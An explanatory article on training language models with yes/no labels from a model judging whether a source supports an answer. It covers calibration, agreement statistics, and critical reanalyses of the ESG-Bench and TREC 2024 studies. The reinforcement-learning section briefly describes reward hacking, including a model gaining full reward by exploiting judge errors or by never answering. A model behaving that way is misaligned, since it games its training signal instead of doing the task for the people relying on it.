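# Training a language model on its own judgement of whether answers are supported by a source

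## What a yes/no support label is and how it is used in training

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token using the probabilities it computes for the next one. People often use these models to answer questions about a document, such as a contract or a company's annual report. Some of the answers contain material that is not in the document, which researchers call hallucination. Further training can reduce hallucination, but a person or a program has to label each example answer as supported by the document or not.

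Human annotators can label whether a source supports an answer, but this is slow and somewhat expensive because they must check every claim against a source that may be many pages long. A cheaper alternative is to give a language model the source passage and the answer and ask whether the passage supports the answer. The model's yes or no is a proxy label, used in place of a human annotation. A model that gives such verdicts is called a judge, and if it also wrote the answer, its verdict is a self-judgement.

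### Supported and true

Suppose the source is this short passage:

> The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in March 1890.

Someone asks when the bridge opened, and a model offers three answers on three tries.

| Answer | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1890. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1901. | No, the passage contradicts it | No |
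| It is a steel bridge that opened in 1890. | No, the passage does not mention steel | Yes |

An answer counts as supported, or grounded, when every claim in it appears in the passage or follows from it. The steel answer fails that test although nothing in it is false. An answer can also be supported but wrong, as "1980" would be if a misprint in the passage gave that as the year.

Requiring support for every claim makes the test strict. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind benchmark of long answers about documents, fails a whole answer if a single informative claim in it is not grounded in the document. Long answers are therefore more likely to fail than short ones. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with three claims would pass 86% of the time and an answer with ten claims 60% of the time.

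*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this distinction. It treats an answer as a set of claims and compares it with a reference text R. Under its "reference faithfulness" criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim for which R does not provide sufficient evidence. Under "factual correctness", an answer is a hallucination only if R contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific, checkable claims (a date, a name, a number) is false. The two criteria give the same verdict on the plain 1890 answer and the 1901 answer, but different verdicts on the steel answer.

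The choice between support and truth as the criterion depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues prefer factual correctness for quiz questions with very short reference answers, where it would be odd to penalise a model for adding a correct detail. They accept that support is often the proper target when the task is to summarise or answer from a given text. Someone who asks what a contract contains does not want the model's general knowledge of contracts mixed in. Support is also more practical to judge, because the judge can check it by reading the passage. To check truth, the judge has to rely on its own memory, which may be the source of the error. The choice affects training because labels for support teach a model to leave out true but unsupported details, such as the steel, and labels for truth do not. From here on, hallucination means content that the given source does not support,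 unless a study uses the word for plain falsehood.

### The question and the two ways to read the verdict

A typical prompt for a judge looks like this:

> Passage: [source text]. Question: [question]. Proposed answer: [answer]. Does the passage support every claim in the proposed answer? Reply with Yes or No only.

The simplest way to get the verdict is to read the word the model writes. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) asked a model "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" and told it to answer Yes or No. They wanted to detect factual errors without any outside source, so their "context" was another text by the same model on the same topic. The wording suits a source passage equally well. GPT-3 replied with a clean Yes or No 98% of the time. They scored Yes as 0, No as 1 and anything else as 0.5, then averaged over 20 comparisons. Weaker models of the day could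 not do the task.

A written yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was. The other method uses the probabilities from which the model picks that word. It goes back to a study from the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model gave to each. They called the probability of "True" P(True). Their prompt contained no source passage, so P(True) was about whether the answer was true, but the same method works for asking whether a passage supports it.

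In practice the probability of "yes" is spread over several tokens, because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different entries in the model's vocabulary. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the variants on each side before comparing them, which for a yes/no prompt comes to

> yes-probability = P(all forms of yes) / (P(all forms of yes) + P(all forms of no)).

If the forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.60, the forms of "no" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20, the yes-probability is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. The developer can then choose a threshold for accepting answers. A high threshold, such as 0.9, keeps fewer unsupported answers but also discards more supported ones.

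A probability of 0.75 means "right three times in four" only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, and that its calibration improved a good deal with twenty examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage in making a chat assistant, gave badly distorted probabilities on related multiple-choice tests, but dividing their raw scores by 2.5 largely corrected this. On a two-way choice, that correction turns a probability of 0.98 into about 0.83.

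The score also doesn't always rank answers well. Phalod had small open models, of roughly one to eight billion parameters, check their own multiple-choice answers for correctness, and measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Qwen-7B reached 89% on a set of hard reasoning questions but 67% on questions built around common misconceptions. On the misconceptions, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was at chance, and the smallest model, TinyLlama, scored 36%, meaning its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its correct ones. The models had no passage to check against, which probably makes the task harder than judging support, but the results are still a good reason to test a judge on the intended task before using its probabilities.

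### Four ways to train on the label

The most direct use of the label is to filter training data. A model answers a few thousand questions, the judge labels each answer, and the developer keeps only the "yes" answers for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce chosen examples. Kadavath and colleagues did not train on their filtered answers, but they found that answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, which is the effect a filter relies on. However, vague answers pass easily. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks why revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply is useless to the user. Jacovi and colleagues check separately whether the response addresses the request, and a training filter needs a similar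 check.

A filter also discards every question the model failed, and these may be the most instructive. A developer may therefore keep the question and replace the "no" answer with an abstention, a reply that the source does not provide the answer. *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "Not provided" as the target where a company report lacks the information, though human annotators supplied its targets. A machine label of "no" means only that the passage does not support this answer, and the passage may still contain a better one. The answer "1901" is correctly labelled "no", but the passage does give the year, so a model trained to abstain here learns to refuse a question it could have answered. The replacement is safe only after a second check confirms that the passage does not answer the question.

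In preference training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the developer pairs one that the judge accepted with one that it rejected. A method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. This suits the problem fairly well because the two answers can be nearly identical. For example, the plain 1890 answer and the steel answer differ mostly in the unsupported detail. If the judge accepts all the answers to a question, or rejects them all, the developer can't form a pair from the labels but could still rank the answers by their yes-probabilities.

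In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward. The model writes an answer, the judge scores it (1 for yes and 0 for no, or the yes-probability itself), and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. The other three uses can run on a fixed set of labels, which a person can inspect before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the answers keep changing in response to the judge, and any kind of unsupported answer that the judge wrongly accepts gets full reward each time the model produces it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task better. Even with a perfect judge, a model rewarded only for support could get full reward by never answering, because "I cannot tell from this passage" makes no claim that needs support.

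### Who labels whom

The term "self-labelling" covers at least three arrangements, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the others.

In self-training, a model writes answers, judges them, and then trains on the ones it selects. Because no stronger model writes any of the answers, a drop in invented claims must come from the selection or from extra practice with the format. A control run on unfiltered answers can rule out the practice explanation. However, a model that misread the passage when writing an answer may misread it the same way when judging it. The labels would then be least reliable on the errors that training is meant to remove.

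In distillation, a strong model writes answers and judges whether they are supported, and a smaller model trains on the ones that pass. The labels are still self-judgements, but the smaller model would probably improve even if they were mediocre, because the strong model writes better answers than it does. An improvement in the smaller model is therefore weak evidence that the labels were accurate. To test the labels, one has to compare the smaller model with one trained on the strong model's unfiltered answers.

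In cross-labelling, one model judges another's answers. This removes the most obvious reason for shared mistakes, though two models with similar training data may still make similar mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues average the scores of judges from three companies, on the grounds that models tend to favour their own outputs.

The prompt can be identical in all three cases. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. If self-judgements are worse than other verdicts, the cause must be the text or the model's weaknesses, unless the prompt reveals who wrote the text.

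### Measuring the quality of the labels

A verdict can be wrong, like any other text a model generates. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, a study of factual errors, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train a second detector to predict whether a model's self-judgement is correct. A judge can call an unsupported answer supported, which is a false acceptance, or call a supported answer unsupported, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of all unsupported answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of all supported answers that it rejects.

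Published papers mostly use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms mean different things in different studies. Valjakka and colleagues count hallucination as the positive class, so their false positive is a good answer wrongly flagged as a hallucination. For Jacovi and colleagues, who count grounded answers as positive, a false positive is a hallucination wrongly judged to be grounded.

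The most common summary figure is plain agreement, the percentage of answers on which the judge and a human annotator give the same label. It can mislead badly when most answers are supported. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall shares of yes and no. It equals the product of their yes shares plus the product of their no shares. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

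Suppose the human and the judge label two batches of 100 answers and agree on 80 in each. Each of them says yes to 50 answers in the even batch and 85 in the lopsided batch.

| | Even batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 75 |
| Human yes, judge no | 10 | 10 |
| Human no, judge yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
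| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 67% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 12% |

For the even batch, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. For the lopsided batch, chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055/0.255, or about 0.22. Kappa is lower there because, if the human's labels are taken as correct, the judge marks ten of the fifteen unsupported answers as supported.

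*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this, in which two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but nearly all of these agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

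Kappa falls as one class becomes rare, even if the labellers are just as skilled. The size of this effect can be estimated with a formula in *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time, on supported and unsupported answers alike, would have a kappa of 0.64 when half the answers are supported and 0.48 when 85% are. A lopsided batch therefore accounts for some of a low kappa, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.22 is larger than we would expect from this effect. Kappas from data sets with different shares of supported answers are also not directly comparable, and verbal scales on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" are rough guides at best.

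*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a judge by balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of the share of supported answers that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported answers that it rejects. A judge that always says yes scores 50%, whatever the mix of answers. In the example above, balanced accuracy is 80% for the even batch and 61% for the lopsided one. The paper also criticises kappa because it measures consistency between two labellers, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. This seems right where the truth is known. With support labels, however, the "truth" is usually another person's reading of the passage, so it is still useful to know how far two people agree before blaming the judge for disagreeing with one of them.

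Choosing a judge model's prompt by accuracy can lead to a worse choice than using balanced accuracy or kappa. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of their judge models, against human labels on a set where the large majority of answers were grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 84% but accepted practically every answer, including 98% of the ungrounded ones. Its balanced accuracy works out at 50% and its kappa at roughly zero, so it was no better than chance at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones. With another prompt, its accuracy was lower, at 81%, but it accepted only 32% of the ungrounded answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of 75% and a kappa of about 0.40.

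Balanced accuracy still gives the two kinds of error equal weight, although they rarely do equal harm in training. When the labels are used to filter training data, a false rejection loses one good example, while a false acceptance adds a hallucination for the model to imitate. If answers labelled "no" are instead turned into abstentions, a false rejection also does harm because it replaces a correct answer with a refusal. A developer therefore needs to know both error rates and the share of answers that were supported.

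## The ESG-Bench case: GPT-4o checks its own answers about company reports

ESG-Bench is a set of questions and answers about company sustainability reports, built at the University of Sheffield. Sun and colleagues had a model judge its own answers, compared the verdicts with human labels, and concluded that such verdicts can serve as training labels. They presented the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in Singapore in January 2026.

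ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. Many jurisdictions now require companies to report on these matters, and the reports can run to hundreds of pages of text, tables and charts.

### The questions, the answers and the human labels

Sun and colleagues took 94 reports, published between 2020 and 2024, from an online database. They drew questions from academic papers, from bodies such as the Carbon Disclosure Project and from ChatGPT, and ESG experts removed redundant or ambiguous ones. They also varied the phrasing to make hallucination more likely, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors. The final set had 270 questions, each about one report. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read text and images, answered each question, cited a page, and stated whether the information came from text, a graphic or a table.

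The annotators were PhD-level students in economics, sustainability and related subjects. Two of them independently gave each answer one of four labels, and a third settled any disagreement by majority vote. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Label | Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The report fully supports the answer | 126 | 46.7% |
| Incomplete | Partly accurate, but key information is missing | 94 | 34.8% |
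| Hallucination | The answer contains fabricated or unsupported information | 42 | 15.6% |
| Answer not found | GPT-4o replied "Not provided" although the report had the answer | 8 | 3.0% |

An annotator wrote a corrected version of every answer not labelled correct. Sun and colleagues call the eight wrong abstentions "omissive hallucinations", though they are not hallucinations in the sense used here. The most common fault by far was incompleteness, which a test of support is not designed to detect.

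The annotators worked in three groups, for which Sun and colleagues report Cohen's kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 68.89%, 73.33% and 86.67%. These may be plain agreement rates, because they match 62, 66 and 78 out of 90, and 90 is a third of 270. Plain agreement on 90 answers is always a whole number of ninetieths, but it would be a considerable coincidence for three kappas to be. If the figures are plain agreement, and each annotator used the four labels in roughly the final proportions, chance agreement would be about 36% and the kappas about 0.51, 0.58 and 0.79. The human labels would then be a less reliable standard than the paper suggests, at least in two of the groups.

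The annotators could also see GPT-4o's answer and page reference when they decided. This saves a lot of searching in a long report, but it may have made them more likely to accept what they were shown.

### How often the self-judgement was right

In a second stage, Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o the background, the question and its own earlier answer, and asked, "can the answer be found in the background knowledge?" GPT-4o had to reply yes or no. They then compared GPT-4o's first answer, the human annotation and GPT-4o's yes-or-no reply in pairs.

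| Comparison | Agreement | Out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer and human annotation | 81.5% | 220 |
| Self-judgement and human annotation | 80.4% | 217 |
| First answer and self-judgement | 83.7% | 226 |

Sun and colleagues take the 80.4% as a sign that GPT-4o can reliably tell whether its answers are grounded. But the self-judgement agreed with the humans slightly less often than the first answer did. A check is useful if it catches errors in the answer, which depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the answer.

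The three percentages are enough to estimate this. Suppose that they all cover the same 270 answers and that every label is two-way. Whenever the three labels are not unanimous, exactly one of them must then differ from the other two. Let *h* be the percentage of cases in which only the human differs, *s* the percentage in which only the self-judgement differs, and *f* the percentage in which only the first answer differs. The disagreement rates give three equations:

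> f + h = 18.5 (first answer against human)
>
> s + h = 19.6 (self-judgement against human)
>
> f + s = 16.3 (first answer against self-judgement)

Adding them and halving gives f + s + h = 27.2. Subtracting each equation from this sum gives h = 10.9, s = 8.7 and f = 7.6. All three labels agree in the remaining 72.8% of cases.

If the human labels are right, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in 18.5% of cases, its self-judgement was wrong in 19.6%, and both were wrong in 10.9%. GPT-4o therefore missed about 59% of its original errors when asked to check them. If the two kinds of error had been independent, they would have coincided in only 3.6% of cases (0.185 × 0.196).

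These numbers are approximate because the assumptions can't hold exactly. Each case without unanimity produces exactly two disagreements among the three pairs, so the total number of disagreements would have to be even, but it is 50 + 53 + 44 = 147. At least one answer must be missing from a comparison or have a label outside the two categories, or one of the percentages is wrong. One such answer would shift the results by a fraction of a percentage point, but a larger mismatch between the sets would make the derivation unreliable.

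The percentages also can't show how much of the overlap comes from the model trusting its own work. Some questions are hard for any reader, and two different models would both tend to fail on them. Some of the human labels are probably wrong too, and where GPT-4o was right both times but the annotators were wrong, the case counts as a repeated error.

Whatever the cause, the overlap limits the self-check's usefulness. The self-check contradicted the first answer in 16.3% of cases. The humans agreed with the first answer in slightly more than half of these (8.7% of all cases, against 7.6% for the self-check), so overruling the first answer each time would have made the results slightly worse.

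Using the self-check as a filter works better. Keeping only the cases where the first answer and the self-judgement agree leaves 83.7% of the data, and 87% of what remains matches the human label (72.8 out of 83.7), up from 81.5% before filtering. The filter removes about 41% of the errors and about 11% of the correct cases. That is a real improvement for one short prompt per answer, but if the errors in the self-judgements had been independent of those in the first answers, the same filter would have left data that was about 95% right.

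### Did the comparison measure support?

All of this assumes that the labels record whether the report supports the answer. Sun and colleagues sort cases into "with answer" and "without answer", but define these terms in two ways. In their account of the comparison, "with answer" means human annotators labelled the answer correct, and "without answer" means they labelled it hallucinated. In the caption to the chart of the same results, "with answer" means the model produced an answer, and "without answer" means it replied "Not provided".

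These definitions give different results when the model gives a wrong answer to a question that the report does answer. Suppose a company reports using 40 million cubic metres of water, and someone asks for the figure.

| Report | Model's reply | Is the question answerable? | Is the reply supported? | Model and human compared on whether an answer was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 40 million | "40 million" | Yes | Yes | Agree |
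| Gives 40 million | "14 million" | Yes | No | Agree |
| Gives 40 million | "Not provided" | Yes | Makes no claim about water use | Disagree |
| Gives no figure | "14 million" | No | No | Disagree |
| Gives no figure | "Not provided" | No | Makes no claim about water use | Agree |

In the second row, the model invented a number, but the case counts as a success because the comparison only checks whether each side gave an answer. Such labels reflect whether a question is answerable. Training on them would teach a model when to abstain, which is valuable, but would not reduce false content in the answers it does give.

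*Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, avoids the problem by making two separate judgements. One is whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer, and the prompt for it contains only the documents and the question. The other grades the model's reply against a reference answer as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means a wrong answer, whatever the documents contain.

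The question put to GPT-4o in the ESG study is ambiguous, because "the answer" could mean either the proposed answer GPT-4o has just been shown or whatever would answer the question about the report. If the proposed answer is "14 million" and the figure in the report is 40 million, a judge should say no under the first reading and yes under the second.

Abstentions make this worse. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4o mostly said "no" when its earlier reply had been "Not provided", and count this as consistency. But a judge that only searches the report for the words "Not provided" will also say "no", without checking whether the report answers the question. Such cases may therefore raise the 83.7% without testing whether GPT-4o can make that check.

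The totals suggest which definition was used. The first answer agreed with the humans in 220 cases, which is exactly the number of answers labelled correct or incomplete (126 + 94). The 50 disagreements would then be the 42 hallucinations and the 8 wrong abstentions. If the comparison had recorded only whether an answer was given, this match would require all 42 hallucinations to concern something the report did not state, with no misread figures among them. That is possible, but it seems more likely that hallucinated answers were counted as "without answer" whatever the report contained. In that case the human labels took account of content, although GPT-4o may still have understood its question differently.

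This reading raises another difficulty, because 228 of the 270 answers were not hallucinations. If the human label is simply "hallucinated or not", a judge that always said yes would agree with the humans in 84.4% of cases, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. But the humans would presumably label correct abstentions "without answer", and each of these would lower the always-yes judge's score by one. Sun and colleagues report that most of GPT-4o's abstentions matched the human view. Eight did not, so at least nine did, which puts the always-yes judge at 219 matches or fewer, against 217 for GPT-4o. If there were 40 correct abstentions, the always-yes judge would drop to 188, well below GPT-4o.

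The written results don't give the number of correct abstentions, the other cell counts (which appear only in a chart) or any kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators. Only limits on kappa can be calculated from the percentages. With 80.4% agreement on a two-way label, kappa can't be above about 0.62, however the cases are distributed. If the human label is "hallucinated or not", with 42 hallucinations, kappa is between −0.07 and 0.51. At 0.51, GPT-4o catches all 42 hallucinations and wrongly rejects 53 other answers, while at −0.07 it catches none and wrongly rejects 11. Agreement with the annotators is 80.4% in both cases, but a developer might be happy to filter data with the first judge and would get no use from the second.

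### Fine-tuning three small models

In the other half of the study, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, Gemma-2-2B from Google and Mistral-7B from Mistral. Each training example had a passage from a report, a question, and a target that was either an answer supported by the passage or "Not provided". The training set had 2,807 examples and the test set had 300, of which 142 were answerable and 158 were not. No report appeared in both sets, so the models could not score well by remembering a report from training.

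It is unclear how 270 annotated answers became 3,107 examples. The paper also describes a larger version of the data with 1,358 correct and 25,516 hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues may have paired each question with many passages from its report. The total is almost exactly 100 times 270, and they offer the data for download in both single-page and full-report versions. Most pages of a report are irrelevant to any given question, which would explain the large number of "unsupported" cases. This is a guess, but if it is right, "hallucinated" in the larger set often means only that the answer is on another page.

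The authors compared the untuned models with three kinds of training. Plain supervised fine-tuning used the target answer alone. The other two added written reasoning (chain of thought) before the answer. In the two-step format, the model first states whether the report answers the question and then gives the answer or "Not provided". In the four-step format, it names the question's topic, picks out the relevant parts of the report, decides whether they answer the question, and then replies.

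Each cell below gives accuracy on answerable questions, then accuracy on unanswerable ones.

| Model | Untuned | Supervised | Two-step reasoning | Four-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68% / 84% | 81% / 99% | 84% / 100% | 92% / 99% |
| Gemma | 58% / 82% | 44% / 80% | 76% / 70% | 91% / 93% |
| Mistral | 77% / 84% | 61% / 97% | 71% / 99% | 81% / 98% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning helped Llama on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Mistral got 21 more unanswerable questions right but 23 fewer answerable ones, so its total went from 242 of 300 to 240. It had mostly learned to say "Not provided" more often, which would have looked like an improvement if only invented answers were measured. Gemma got worse on both kinds of question, which suggests that the training went badly. All the models had the same training settings, including 20 passes through the data, and these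 may not have suited the smallest model.

Four-step reasoning gave the highest total for all three models. Its advantage over the two-step format was greatest on answerable questions, where Llama gained 12 correct answers, Gemma 21 and Mistral 14. Both formats include an explicit decision about whether the report answers the question, so the benefit probably comes from finding the relevant text first. Compared with its untuned version, Mistral still improved almost entirely in abstaining. It got 115 of the 142 answerable questions right, up from 110, which could easily be chance.

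Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other data sets, HaluEval and BioASQ, which has biomedical questions based on scientific papers. These are the percentages of all 400 test cases that each model got right, calculated from the published counts.

| Data set and model | Untuned | Supervised | Four-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, Llama | 71.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| HaluEval, Gemma | 90.0% | 67.0% | 94.0% |
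| HaluEval, Mistral | 85.3% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| BioASQ, Llama | 82.3% | 81.3% | 94.5% |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 89.8% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| BioASQ, Mistral | 93.5% | 95.5% | 98.3% |

Four-step training beat the untuned model in all six cases, which is good evidence that the format is useful beyond company reports. The authors say the gains transferred to other benchmarks, but they trained a fresh model on each data set's own examples (16,000 for HaluEval and 6,040 for BioASQ), so only the method transferred. The results don't show whether a model trained on company reports would invent less when answering questions about medicine.

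On HaluEval, plain supervised training made Gemma too willing to answer. Its accuracy on "without answer" cases fell from 93% to 42%, while its accuracy on "with answer" cases rose from 87% to 93%. The same kind of training had made Mistral too cautious on company reports.

It is also unclear what "without answer" means in the HaluEval results. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines hallucination as content that conflicts with the source or that factual knowledge can't verify, which is broader than lack of support. According to *CHORD* (2026), a later study of hallucination detection, each item in the question-answering part of the set has a knowledge passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated one. The passage is meant to support the right answer, so every question should be answerable. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report 204 "without answer" test cases from HaluEval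 and don't explain how they made them. They may have shown the model the hallucinated answer and asked whether the passage supported it, or they may have swapped in passages that didn't fit. The first procedure tests support and the second tests answerability, so the "without answer" results may measure different skills on different data sets.

### From agreement to training labels

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's verdicts "can serve as an effective proxy supervision signal" for training models to hallucinate less, citing both the agreement figures and the training results. However, according to their method section, human annotators supplied the answers and the labels for whether a question was answerable. GPT-4o's stated contribution to the reasoning examples was to name the topic in the four-step format. The researchers report no training run in which GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts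 replaced human labels, and their training table compares formats for the examples, not sources of labels.

The claim therefore rests on the figures for agreement between GPT-4o and the human labellers. The authors first use these figures to check that the human labels are reliable, then treat them as proof that GPT-4o is reliable. Agreement between two labellers is some evidence for both, but the authors can't validate each by assuming the other is reliable, especially when one has just read the other's answers.

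There is still a reasonable case for their conclusion. The self-judgement's rate of agreement with trained annotators was within about one percentage point of the first answer's, and the annotators did not always agree with each other. If the kappas are plain agreement rates, pairs of annotators gave the same label 76% of the time on average, though they chose from four labels instead of two. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are then likely to be the annotators'. Self-judgement also saves a lot of labour, since each human label took at least two specialists. And if the overlap estimate is roughly right, filtering by the verdicts would have improved the data, although by less than one would expect from the headline agreement.

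The judge, GPT-4o, is also an old model. OpenAI (2026) retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, a month before the conference proceedings appeared, though developers could still use it at the time. A current model would probably match the annotators more often, but it would also make different mistakes in its first answers, so the 59% overlap may not apply to it. A direct test would be to train the same three models twice on the same questions and passages, once with the human labels and once with the judge's, and compare how often each version invents an answer and how often it refuses to give one that the report contains.

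## How closely model verdicts match human annotators

The 80.4% agreement in the ESG-Bench study does not show whether GPT-4o was mostly too lenient or too strict. An earlier, larger study compared the same model with human judges on answers from many systems, and its published counts show where the two differed.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares research groups' search systems on the same questions. One of TREC's 2024 contests was for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages and writes an answer that cites them sentence by sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges whom NIST had trained to check these citations.

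The answers came from 45 contest entries and covered 36 questions from Bing search logs. For each answer sentence, GPT-4o and a human judged only the first passage cited, which was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They chose between full support (the passage backs everything in the sentence), partial support and no support. The humans worked from scratch on 22 of the questions (6,742 sentence-passage pairs) and saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own on the other 14 (4,165 pairs).

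When human annotators labelled from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Thakur and colleagues give the totals and most of the individual percentages in their text, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Human label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
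| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

Chance agreement with these totals is 34%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the humans, giving a higher label in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. It chose "no support" 1,211 times, while the humans chose it 2,338 times. In the most common type of disagreement, 15.1% of all pairs, the human saw no support and GPT-4o saw some.

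GPT-4o's leniency as a yes/no judge would depend on whether "partial" support counts as a yes. Under the strict definition, only "full" support counts. GPT-4o and the human annotators then agree on 74% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.47, and GPT-4o accepts about 26% of the sentences that the humans reject and rejects about 26% of those they accept. If "partial" also counts, agreement is almost the same at 75%, but GPT-4o accepts about 60% of the sentences that the humans reject and rejects only about 7% of those they accept. Most of its leniency therefore comes from giving partial credit, and a strict definition of support removes much of it. These figures are calculated from three-way labels, though, and GPT-4o might divide the cases differently if it had only two options.

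A developer can also use the table to judge how well GPT-4o's labels would filter the data. The humans found full support in 41% of all pairs, and in 66% of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled "full". Keeping only the pairs labelled "full" would improve the data a lot, but by the humans' standard about a third of them would still contain something unsupported.

Exact agreement was 72% (a kappa of about 0.57) on the questions where the humans saw GPT-4o's label first. The questions were different, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole increase. But the humans seem to have deferred to GPT-4o on borderline cases. The share of pairs with "none" from the human and "partial" from GPT-4o fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%, while the share with "none" from the human and "full" from GPT-4o stayed at about 6%. Labels made this way are a poor test of the judge that helped to make them. The same caution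 applies to *AuthTrace* (2026), a study of questions about a single author's writings, in which a reviewer marked "agree" or "disagree" for a model's verdicts on individual pieces of evidence. The reviewer agreed with 91.2% of one kind of verdict and 88.4% of another.

### Why rankings agree when labels do not

TREC exists to compare systems, so Thakur and colleagues also scored each system, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. They ranked the systems once by the human labels and once by GPT-4o's, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79, so roughly nine pairs in ten were in the same order in both rankings.

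GPT-4o and human annotators can rank systems similarly despite only 56% agreement on single labels, because a system's score is an average. Over all the pairs judged from scratch, the human labels average 0.53 and GPT-4o's average 0.64. If GPT-4o is about equally lenient to every system, all the scores rise by a similar amount and the order stays the same. The remaining differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out. From the table, the difference between the two labels for a single pair has a standard deviation of about 0.39. Each system had about 150 pairs, so if the errors were independent, its average would typically be off by only 0.03 (0.39 divided by the square root of 150). The scores of the sixteen best systems alone ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, so errors of this size would mainly swap systems with similar scores.

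*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared NIST's human judges with a different model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B, in the next year's contest. The humans and the model again ranked the systems in much the same order, but they agreed a good deal less on a system's score for a single question.

Similar averages can hide even larger disagreements. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policy from retrieved documents. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well the documents supported each answer, from 0 to 2. The paper calls them "closely aligned" because their average scores were 1.667 and 1.632. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40, even with partial credit for near misses. Most of the answers must have had high scores, which lowers kappa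 somewhat, but two judges can also reach the same average while marking down different answers.

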